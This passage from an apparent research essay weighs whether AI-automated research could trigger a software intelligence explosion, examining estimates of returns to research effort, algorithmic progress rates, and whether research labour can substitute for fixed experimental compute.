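The cause of the decline is also in dispute. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* accepts that the number of researchers has risen sharply while productivity has grown at its old rate, but challenges the usual explanation that ideas are getting harder to find. Output per researcher could also fall because institutions use researchers badly. The formula for *r* can't be used to distinguish these causes. The distinction matters for automated research because AI systems would also face a shortage of easy ideas, but might avoid some of the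 inefficiencies of human institutions.

### Software and AI

Epoch AI has estimated *r* for several kinds of software. Its researchers Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho surveyed the methods in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For image recognition, they used the number of researchers in the field as a proxy for research effort, then fitted *r* statistically because the data are noisy. Forethought collected the results.

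| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition (training compute) | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training data) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1.1 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 |

The estimate of *r* for image recognition is the most relevant to modern AI, and its 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. At the central value of 1.4, each doubling of efficiency takes about 64% more cumulative effort than the last, well below the 100% at which acceleration stops. At the bottom of the range, it takes about 138% more. The true uncertainty is wider than this range because headcount is a crude measure of effort. For example, if newer researchers contributed less on average than earlier ones, effective effort grew more slowly than headcount and the true *r*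 is higher than estimated.

Forethought also made a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year, which gives an *r* of about 4. But few programmers invent algorithms. Close to half of the classes also barely improved, which puts their *r* near zero however quickly the workforce grew.

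To get from these figures to modern AI, Forethought made three adjustments:

- **Improvements that multiply each other.** Better training algorithms combine with post-training enhancements, such as fine-tuning and software that lets a model use tools, and with methods that make a model run faster. This could raise *r* by up to a factor of two.
- **New capabilities.** Most of the estimates measure how cheaply software does an old task, and leave out much of the value of doing new ones. This could plausibly raise *r* by another factor of two.
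- **Fixed hardware.** Researchers made their past discoveries while computing power was growing. Some of the algorithms they found may have been easy discoveries at a scale that nobody had tried before, and the supply of those would end if the chips stayed the same. This lowers *r*.

The best guess was about 1 to 4 after the upward adjustments, and about 0.5 to 2 after also allowing for fixed hardware.

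All three adjustments are judgements, and they can change the estimate of *r* by more than the raw estimates differ from 1. The case for the upward adjustments is also incomplete. If training algorithms improve threefold a year and post-training methods improve another threefold, counting both doubles the exponential growth rate of efficiency, but it doubles *r* only if the researchers already counted produced both improvements. If a second group worked on post-training, research effort grew by more than the original count shows, and the upward adjustment should be smaller.

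The final range is centred, in proportional terms, on the threshold of *r* = 1. Forethought assumes that software takes a month to double when full automation arrives. On that assumption, and ignoring any duplication of work, the first four doublings take 30, 60, 120 and 240 days if *r* is 0.5, and 30, 21, 15 and 11 days if *r* is 2.

### How fast have AI algorithms improved?

The numerator in the formula is uncertain too. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Its rougher analyses of shorter periods found doubling times of four to six months for translation, four months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota.

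*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a nearly threefold gain each year. This estimate covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with two estimates for the entire process of building a model. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) put the gain at 3.5-fold a year, and in February 2026 Ho put it at tenfold.

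Growth in research effort is easier to observe, though only roughly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They combine such inputs by weighting the growth of each by its share of research spending. One estimate attributes about a third of the cost of developing models to researchers' salaries. If the remaining two-thirds goes to compute, staff grow 2.5-fold and experimental compute grows as fast as the total stock of chips, then the growth rate of effort is

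(1/3 × ln 2.5) + (2/3 × ln 3.3) ≈ 1.1,

which is a tripling every year. The next table shows *r* at that rate, and also if effort only doubled each year, as it would if staff were the only input and grew at the bottom of the estimated range.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | *r* if effort doubles each year | *r* if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (pretraining only) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
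| 3.5-fold (entire process) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (entire process) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

If effort triples each year, the threefold estimate puts *r* at the threshold and the tenfold estimate puts it well above. The error in a single estimate can also be large enough to put *r* on either side of the threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the eight-month doubling time is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. With effort tripling, *r* could then be between 0.5 and 1.5. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that pretraining efficiency rose 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale, and even the faster rate gives an *r* of about 0.8.

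The threefold and tenfold figures differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, so it leaves out post-training enhancements, which often produce gains in particular domains that would otherwise take more than five times the training compute. The tenfold figure already includes these enhancements, so applying Forethought's adjustment for improvements that multiply each other would count those gains twice.

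The rest may come from poor data. Cunningham and colleagues describe estimates of training compute for models released since 2024 as uncertain. If a company tripled its training compute in a year but outsiders thought it had stayed the same, they would credit the difference to better algorithms, and a true 3.3-fold gain from algorithms would look like a tenfold one.

Growth in research effort, the denominator of *r*, is also hard to measure. The staff figures include people who do no research, and there are no public data on how much inference compute companies use for research. If this compute is growing faster than the other inputs, *r* is lower than the table shows. But companies also use ideas that outsiders publish, so the right measure may be effort across the whole field, which could be growing more slowly than effort at the leading companies. If effort across the field grew 50% a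 year, a threefold annual gain in efficiency would imply an *r* of 2.7. The threefold estimate also covers 2012 to 2023, while most of the staffing data come from later years.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found a faster rate of improvement, with the cost of a given level of AI performance falling about 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks. This figure can't be used directly in the formula, where it would give an *r* of 2.3 with effort tripling, because the cost of using a model also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. Running costs still matter to the feedback loop because they determine how many automated researchers a company can afford. Forethought therefore used a six-month doubling time for both training efficiency and running costs, a middle value between eight months for the former and about four months for the latter.

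### Are ideas in AI getting harder to find?

In their November 2026 post *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas studied the returns to research effort. According to Smith's (2026) summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they compared AI progress with research spending and estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement. They found that progress had accelerated, but each unit of it had cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

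Cunningham and colleagues note that earlier studies by Erdil and colleagues and by Forethought also put φ below 1 for software. Forethought still considers a software intelligence explosion quite possible, because *r* can be above 1 even when φ is below 1.

A rising cost per unit of progress is also consistent with an *r* of 1 or more. Suppose research spending triples every year while training compute and the prices of researchers and chips stay constant. If *r* is 1, efficiency triples each year and the ECI rises by about 7 points. If *r* is 2, efficiency rises ninefold each year and the ECI rises by about 14 points. The cost of a point triples every year in both cases, even though an *r* of 1 is at the threshold and an *r* of 2 is far above it. Evidence against acceleration would be efficiency growing more slowly than research effort.

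Spending is also an imperfect measure of effort, because prices change. Cunningham and colleagues recommend dividing spending by an index of researcher wages and compute prices, but no existing index suits AI research, where the price of compute falls quickly and wages do not. Ignoring a fall in input prices makes *r* look too high. For example, if spending tripled while input prices fell by 20% overall, real effort would rise 3.75-fold, and a threefold gain in efficiency would imply an *r* of 0.83 instead of 1.

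In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Harrison (2024) examined AI papers from 1983 to 2023, drawn from twelve long-standing journals and from widely cited preprints, and found that the average numbers of citations and co-authors had both risen. Earlier studies found a similar pattern in mathematics and economics. The pattern suggests a growing "burden of knowledge", meaning that researchers have to learn more before they can contribute. This evidence doesn't give a value for *r*, and it may apply less to AI systems, which can absorb a large literature in training and pass what they know to every copy.

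The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If low returns to research were the only reason the loop falls short, *r* would be between 0.1 and 0.2, far below every estimate in the table of software fields. His estimate is consistent with those only if other parts of the loop are also weak, such as the amount of useful research that a more capable model adds.

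### Would an automated laboratory get the same returns?

Even a precise estimate of *r* for the past decade might not apply to a laboratory run by AI systems on a fixed stock of chips. AI companies added both people and compute during that decade, while an automated laboratory would add only labour. Its gains would depend on how much of the past progress came from adding people rather than compute.

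Suppose that efficiency triples each year while staff grow 2.5-fold and experimental compute 3.3-fold. If all the gain is credited to researchers, the return to labour is ln 3 / ln 2.5, or 1.2, and progress in an automated laboratory would accelerate. If credit is divided in proportion to spending, labour gets a third of it. The return to all inputs together is then about 1, but the return to labour alone is only about 0.33, because doubling the labour raises total effort by just 26%. If efficiency grows tenfold instead of threefold, the two estimates of the return to labour are 2.5 and 0.7. The division of credit can therefore matter as much as the disputed rate of algorithmic progress.

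These calculations may be too pessimistic because they assume that a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed amount of experimentation. If better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, the same chips can test more ideas. In the best case, the number of experiments would rise in proportion to efficiency, and the loop would again get the full return of about 1. Relying on spending shares may also make the estimates too high or too low. The shares measure each input's contribution only if companies divide their budgets so that the last dollar spent on staff buys as much progress as the last dollar spent on compute. Even then, they hold only near the current mix of staff and compute, and a laboratory with a thousand times the labour and no extra chips would be far from it.

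The historical record doesn't easily show how much AI progress came from research staff and how much from compute, because the two grew at nearly the same pace and almost any split fits the data about equally well. One way around this is to compare companies at times when staff and compute had different relative prices. To do this, Whitfill and Wu (2025) assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, but Cunningham and colleagues regard the findings as inconclusive.

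An automated laboratory would also add a different kind of labour. The field has grown mainly by adding people from the same range of human ability, so past data are little help in predicting what a better kind of researcher would find. They may not even be a good guide to the effect of adding copies of one AI system. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues from experiments that agents working in parallel get through many problems faster but soon stop getting better at hard ones. If research on algorithms works the same way, an *r* estimated from human headcounts would overstate what a million identical researchers could do. Copies of a single model may all try the same approach and miss the same solution, whereas human researchers bring different training and ideas.

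## Can more research labour make up for a fixed amount of experimental compute?

An automated laboratory could add researchers much faster than chips. But researchers can rarely tell by argument alone whether a new way of training AI systems works, so they have to train models and measure the results. A million automated researchers sharing one cluster of chips would have to queue to run these experiments, and the extra researchers would be of limited use if they spent most of their time waiting.

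Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 10%, or $500 million, went to final training runs. If the other $4.5 billion had all gone to experiments costing $5 million each, a hundredth of the spending on final runs, it would have paid for 900 experiments. That is one a year for every 1,100 of the million researchers. If each experiment had cost $5,000 instead, almost every researcher could have run one. The objection therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from very small experiments.

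The real number of experiments was lower, because the $4.5 billion also covered other work, such as generating synthetic training data. The spending figures come from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. Like OpenAI, two smaller Chinese companies spent a small share of their R&D compute spending on final runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

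### The elasticity of substitution

To model how far one input can make up for a shortage of another, economists often use a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. It combines experimental compute *K* and research labour *L* into a single research input *F*:

*F* = [*γ* · *K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *γ*) · *L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The weight *γ* (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in a fixed ratio, like taxis and drivers. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra labour helps, but a shortage of compute caps the research input. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is exactly 1, the formula above is undefined and *F* becomes *K*^*γ* · *L*^(1 − *γ*), which grows without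 limit as labour increases, but with diminishing returns.

For example, suppose the weights are equal, compute stays at 1 and labour rises from 1 to 1,000. At σ = 0.5, the research input is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or just under 2. Even infinite labour would only remove the second term, so the research input cannot exceed 2. The table shows the research input for other values.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
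|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 2.4 with ten times the labour, but by a factor of more than 100,000 with a million times the labour. Evidence from ordinary changes in staffing is therefore a poor guide to what a huge automated workforce could do.

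Whitfill and Wu put *F* in place of labour in the Jones equation and worked out when AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would produce explosive growth:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1, the same as in the model without experiments.
- If σ is 1, the condition is φ + (1 − *γ*)λ > 1, so labour's contribution shrinks with its weight.
- If σ is below 1, the condition is φ > 1, because the research input eventually stops growing.

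With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the total is 1.1 when σ is above 1, and progress accelerates. At σ = 1 with equal weights, the total is 0.8, and progress fizzles even though there is no ceiling. When σ is below 1, acceleration requires φ to be above 1, which is a much harder condition to meet. A fixed team of human researchers would then already produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

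These conditions concern the long run. Even if the research input could never exceed 32 times its starting level, progress could still become 8 times as fast when λ is 0.6. It would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

### Estimating σ from what AI companies buy

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the way companies responded to changing prices. A company that minimises its costs will use more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and σ determines how much more:

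ln(compute per researcher) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute).

If wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher doesn't change when σ is 0, rises tenfold when σ is 1, and rises about 380-fold when σ is 2.58. The slope of a line fitted to companies' choices is therefore an estimate of σ.

Whitfill and Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They gave each company its own constant so that permanent differences between companies would not affect the slope. They also assumed that AI systems had contributed no research labour before 2025. In this baseline version, they estimated a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

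They then considered the possibility that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. A test that was informative for GPT-2 might reveal little about a model trained with thousands of times as much compute. In this second version, the input that researchers need is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments whose size is a fixed fraction of the largest training run. Whitfill and Wu defined this number as

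*E* = *x* × (research compute / training compute),

where *x* reflects how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a run at a thousandth of frontier scale is informative enough, *x* is 1,000.

This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rises.

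The two estimates differ so much because near-frontier experiments became more expensive while compute became cheaper. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a thousandfold, an experiment at 1% of frontier scale costs a hundred times as much as before. Labour's share of spending fell over the period studied. In the baseline, this means companies shifted spending towards an input that was getting cheaper, as they do when inputs are substitutes. In the second version, that input was getting more expensive, and companies spent a larger share on it because they couldn't use labour instead.

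Under the baseline estimate, a software-only explosion, meaning one on a fixed stock of chips, could still happen if *r* is above 1. The second estimate would rule it out unless AI systems found ways to run more near-frontier experiments on the same chips.

### How reliable are the estimates?

The greatest weakness is the measure of research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Assuming a constant ratio fixes the number of near-frontier experiments throughout the period, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong. The exact ratio matters little, since replacing a third with nine would change only the constant in the regression.

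The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression. The left side is a third of training compute divided by headcount, and the right side controls for training compute, so only headcount is left to explain. The near-zero estimate therefore means that, for a given amount of training compute, headcount barely responded to relative prices. That could be because labour can't replace experiments, or because companies hired as fast as they could whatever the price.

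Whitfill and Wu point out that if the baseline were correct, controlling for training compute should not have changed the estimate of σ. The estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10, which appears to count against the baseline. But this test is hard to interpret when research compute is calculated from training compute, because the control then absorbs most of the variation that the regression is supposed to explain.

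The other data have problems too. The headcounts include operations and product staff. The most reliable wage data come from financial statements, which cover DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI only from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They also had to guess which chips each company was using in each year.

Their robustness checks show which conclusions depend on these choices.

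| Data used | σ, baseline | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout, but their baseline estimate of σ falls below 1 when they calculate compute prices differently, which would make compute and labour complements rather than substitutes. The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because with equal weights a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at more than 300 times the present research input. The estimate from 2020 onwards doesn't clearly exclude values below 1 either, since its standard error is about 0.7.

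The estimates could also be misleading because compute per researcher might affect wages. If researchers learned to use more compute productively, companies might buy more of it and also pay researchers more, even if neither input could replace the other. Whitfill and Wu tried to avoid this problem by using only the part of the wage variation that could be predicted from local pay for skilled workers. The estimates barely changed, at 2.77 and 0.13. They differ mainly because one is based on raw compute and the other on near-frontier experiments, and 27 observations are too few to settle the disagreement.

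### Do estimates from other industries apply?

Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier used a σ of 0.7, taken from a study of US manufacturing, to illustrate how compute could stop a software-only explosion. With equal weights, this caps the research input at about five times its present level. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reports that estimates of σ across the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which put the cap at about 2 to 100 times the present level.

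Davidson gives several reasons not to apply these values to AI research. The values usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an automated laboratory might increase it a thousandfold or more. They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because producers eventually reorganise their work around the abundant input. This may take factories decades, but fast-thinking AI systems might do it in days or weeks.

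He also estimates σ from the maximum speed-up that more researchers could provide. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of less than 10, and somewhat implausible that the factor would be less than 30. He therefore puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. He bases these limits on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not on measurements.

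The ceilings also depend heavily on Davidson's assumption of equal weights. If companies minimise costs, compute's weight equals its share of research spending, which may be nearer two-thirds than half. At σ = 0.83, a weight of two-thirds would lower the ceiling from 32 to about 7.6. Someone who shares Davidson's view that a ceiling below 10 is implausible would then have to either assume a higher σ than his lower limit or reject the CES function over such a wide range.

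### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson replies more directly that abundant labour would change how a laboratory uses its compute. Researchers could run smaller experiments, choose and design them better, and write more efficient code.

Smaller experiments offer the largest potential gain. If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale is as informative as a full-sized one, researchers can test a thousand times as many ideas on the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales. For example, researchers use scaling laws to predict a large model's error from runs of much smaller ones. But a scaling law describes how one method behaves as scale increases, whereas researchers comparing two methods need to know whether the one that is better at small scale will still be better at large scale.

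Small experiments may often be a poor guide to what works at scale, so an automated laboratory that relied on them could discard some of its best ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) reports that some innovations bring large gains only in large models. These innovations can look modest in small runs, and some might even reduce performance. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) likewise describes research suggesting that the algorithms most valuable at scale take the most compute to find and validate.

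AI systems might learn to extrapolate from small experiments better than people do, which would raise *x* in Whitfill and Wu's formula. If *x* rose from 100 to 1,000, a laboratory could run ten times as many useful experiments with the same chips. One such improvement would raise the ceiling but not remove it. For progress to keep accelerating, *x* would have to keep rising as AI improved, but at some point an experiment becomes too small to provide any information about a frontier model.

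Choosing experiments better has a clearer limit. If researchers currently learn something useful from one experiment in ten, perfect selection could make experimentation at most ten times as productive. Researchers could gain more by designing experiments to yield more information per run and by stopping unpromising runs early. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed.

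Davidson also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. If this is even roughly right, good judgement can make up for a lot of compute, and a ceiling of 2 is far too low. But these are eight guesses about differences within the human range, so they can't show how much improvement is possible beyond the best people.

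More efficient code would help because experiments waste a lot of computing time. Denain and Wu explain that research typically uses chips less fully than final training runs do, because the chips sit idle between runs, during debugging and after failed jobs. If experiments used 10% of a chip's theoretical capacity and automated engineers raised this to 40%, the same chips could run four times as many experiments, or at most ten times as many if the code were perfect.

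Together, these improvements could still be large. If smaller experiments and better selection each brought a tenfold gain, and better code brought a fourfold gain, a laboratory could learn 400 times as much from the same chips. That would allow a period of rapid progress even if σ were close to zero. But once researchers had used up these gains, each new idea would still take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

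### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

If one of Davidson's replies is right, there may be no ceiling. If better algorithms also let experiments at a given capability use less compute, the number of those experiments that can be run on the same hardware grows along with the number of automated researchers.

In the CES function, doubling both inputs doubles the research input, whatever the value of σ. So if labour and experiments both rise in proportion to efficiency, the research input does too, and the condition for acceleration returns to φ + λ > 1, even if σ is as low as 0.1.

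The counterargument is that researchers need experiments near the frontier, not at a fixed level of capability. With a fixed stock of chips, the largest possible training run always uses the same amount of computation, and so does a test at 1% of that size. Better algorithms therefore make the model trained in each test more capable, but they don't let researchers run more tests. For this reason, Whitfill and Wu leave out algorithmic gains when they count near-frontier experiments.

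Davidson answers that this argument "proves too much". Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. Yet algorithmic progress didn't slow, as it should have if those experiments had been the bottleneck.

This is good evidence against a very low σ. If the number of near-frontier experiments halved while research labour grew tenfold, research input would have fallen by about 5% at σ = 0.5 with equal weights. Since φ is below 1, even a constant research input should have slowed percentage growth in efficiency.

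The evidence is weaker for individual companies. A company that raises its spending on each model from $1 million to $100 million can raise its spending on experiments by the same factor, and so keep running the same number of tests at 1% of the model's size. The worldwide number of such tests could therefore fall while leading laboratories ran as many as before. Larger training runs may also have contributed directly to algorithmic progress, because some innovations are useful only in large models.

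Davidson adds that AI can improve by several routes, so a compute bottleneck would stop progress only if it affected all of them. If new architectures need large experiments, researchers might instead work on better training data or on scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. This makes a complete halt less likely, but it is weaker support for continued acceleration, because the routes that need little compute might run out of improvements first.

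Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. A 100,000-fold increase is about 75 ECI points by the earlier conversion, so his estimate is for a very large explosion and doesn't rule out smaller ones. He expects limited experimental compute to have little effect at first and to slow progress substantially only after research labour has grown by several factors of ten.

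He also thinks the returns to research are comfortably high enough for an explosion if σ is 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, reach a less favourable result for the same σ. As in the earlier calculation, they multiply the return by labour's share of research spending, which is a third. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Dividing by three gives 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold.

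The full 1.2 to 1.9 would apply again if the compute needed for each experiment fell in proportion to gains in algorithmic efficiency. Whether the supply of useful experiments grows with algorithmic efficiency may therefore matter more than the value of σ.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill argue that existing data can't settle whether more research labour can make up for a fixed amount of experimental compute. They propose that a company or funder randomly assign different compute budgets to researchers and compare how much algorithmic progress they make. Random assignment would remove a problem in the historical data, which is that the companies with the most compute also tend to attract the best researchers. They also suggest testing how well algorithms discovered in small training runs work in large ones, which would show whether small experiments can replace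 near-frontier ones.

They don't expect these tests to end the debate. Checking whether an innovation works at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. A check that needs no experiments would be to see whether most advances come from laboratories with a lot of compute or from the same few researchers wherever they work.

The main work from autumn 2026 offers no better estimate of σ. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed and ask for more data. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model of automated research published in October, acknowledges that experimental compute could be a bottleneck but leaves a full analysis of its role to future work.

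Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour as well as compute. This would be expensive with human researchers, so companies could use AI labour instead. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling labour would be a poor way to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. With equal weights and fixed compute, it raises the research input by 33% at σ = 0.5, 41% at σ = 1 and 46% at σ = 2, and research output is so noisy that these differences would be hard to detect. A hundredfold increase would make the differences much larger, raising the input to about 2, 10 and 30 times its starting level at the same values of σ. Few companies could hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but a company could run a hundred times as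 many AI agents on a small project while keeping the project's experimental compute fixed.

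## Does acceleration need training compute to keep growing?

AI capability has grown over a period in which developers trained each generation of models on far more compute than the last. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year. With their slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit of natural logarithm, and 4.5 as the middle value for compute, the yearly gains are:

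- **Training compute:** 6.5 × ln 4.5 ≈ 9.8 points
- **Algorithms:** 6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7.1 points
- **Both together:** about 17 points

This split is calculated from published estimates, not measured directly. It suggests that if training compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate as before, the ECI would rise by about 7 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that it has actually risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. To sustain that rate on fixed compute, algorithms would have to improve about tenfold every year (e^(15/6.5)).

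The close match between 17 and 15 points a year is partly luck. The two growth rates come mostly from data before 2024, when the ECI was rising only about half as fast as it has since. The slope may also be too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and a regression on compute alone could count gains from algorithms as gains from compute. If the true slope were 4.5, maintaining 15 points a year on fixed compute would require algorithms to improve 28-fold each year rather than tenfold. The estimated shares of growth, about 58% from compute and 42% from algorithms, are more reliable than the totals because they don't depend on the slope.

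A tenfold yearly improvement is also the highest current estimate of algorithmic progress. If that estimate is right, algorithms alone account for the whole observed trend, and compute contributed nothing. With compute also growing 4.5-fold a year, the formula would give 25 points a year, which nobody has observed. It is hard to tell which figure is wrong because training compute since 2024 is uncertain.

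The split also treats the two sources as independent, so that algorithmic efficiency would keep tripling regardless of what happened to compute. This is doubtful even if we set aside the compute needed for experiments, because some algorithms are only worth using in large models.

### Algorithms that pay off at large scale

By an earlier estimate, the training efficiency of language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the inventions responsible. They took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern parts with older ones. For example, they replaced the method for tracking word order and the procedure for adjusting the model's parameters. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.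 Most of the modern parts reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

Together, the tested changes, including the switch from older LSTM networks to transformers, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for untested changes, such as better training data, raise the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

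Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, and the difference between the two accounted for most of the missing progress. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy error level and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the compute typical of notable AI models in 2017, the factor is about 77.

The gap widens because error falls faster with compute for transformers than for LSTMs. Suppose the avoidable part of the error falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) for an LSTM and *C*^(−*b*) for a transformer, where *C* is training compute and *b* is larger than *a*. The factor by which switching to a transformer reduces the compute needed to match an LSTM then grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*), where *C* is the LSTM's compute. If *a* were 0.08 and *b* were 0.10, a thousandfold increase in compute would make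 this factor about four times as large, even if nobody invented anything new.

A change in how developers divided their compute had a similar effect. Early scaling laws led them to put most of a growing budget into larger models and too little into training data. The "Chinchilla" scaling laws of 2022 showed that model size and training data should grow together. The old rule wasted little compute in small models, but the waste grew with scale, and by 2023 correcting it improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7.

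At the compute typical of notable models in 2023, the switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7 and everything else for about 2.6. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360, and the first two make up 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data or from many small improvements that the experiments left out.

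Part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress was therefore a by-product of growing compute. The transformer dates from 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2023 as models grew. Such gains would stop as soon as compute stopped growing, so the figure of 7 points a year in the split above is probably too high. The measured rate also depends heavily on the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use a "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the network for each word. The series improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all against ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them is a constant factor of two.

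A laboratory with a large but fixed stock of chips might still make fast progress. If researchers in 2012 had owned enough chips to train a typical notable model of 2023, the same inventions would have brought them the same 3,360-fold gain without any growth in compute. Because the value of some methods depends on scale, fixed compute would still limit the laboratory in two ways. Its existing methods couldn't become more valuable through growth in compute, and it couldn't use methods that need larger models than it can train. How much these limits would slow progress depends on how many undiscovered methods need such models, which can't be learned from experiments on past methods.

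The evidence also involves a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and the fitted curves start at 10^16 arithmetic operations, while the figures for 2023 are for 1.3 × 10^22. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the factor of 352 a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments cover the first phase of training up to 2023, so they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress since.

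### What if capability stalls without more compute?

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case to show what is at stake. The usual model multiplies algorithmic efficiency *A* by training compute *T*, so better algorithms raise capability *C* without limit even if *T* never changes. Their alternative is

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*.

Better algorithms now help only while *A* is below *T*. Suppose *T* is 100. Raising *A* from 20 to 100 raises *C* from 2,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* from 100 to a million adds nothing. Capability stays at *T*² until *T* grows, so an automated laboratory that developed even better algorithms would have to wait for more chips before it could benefit from them.

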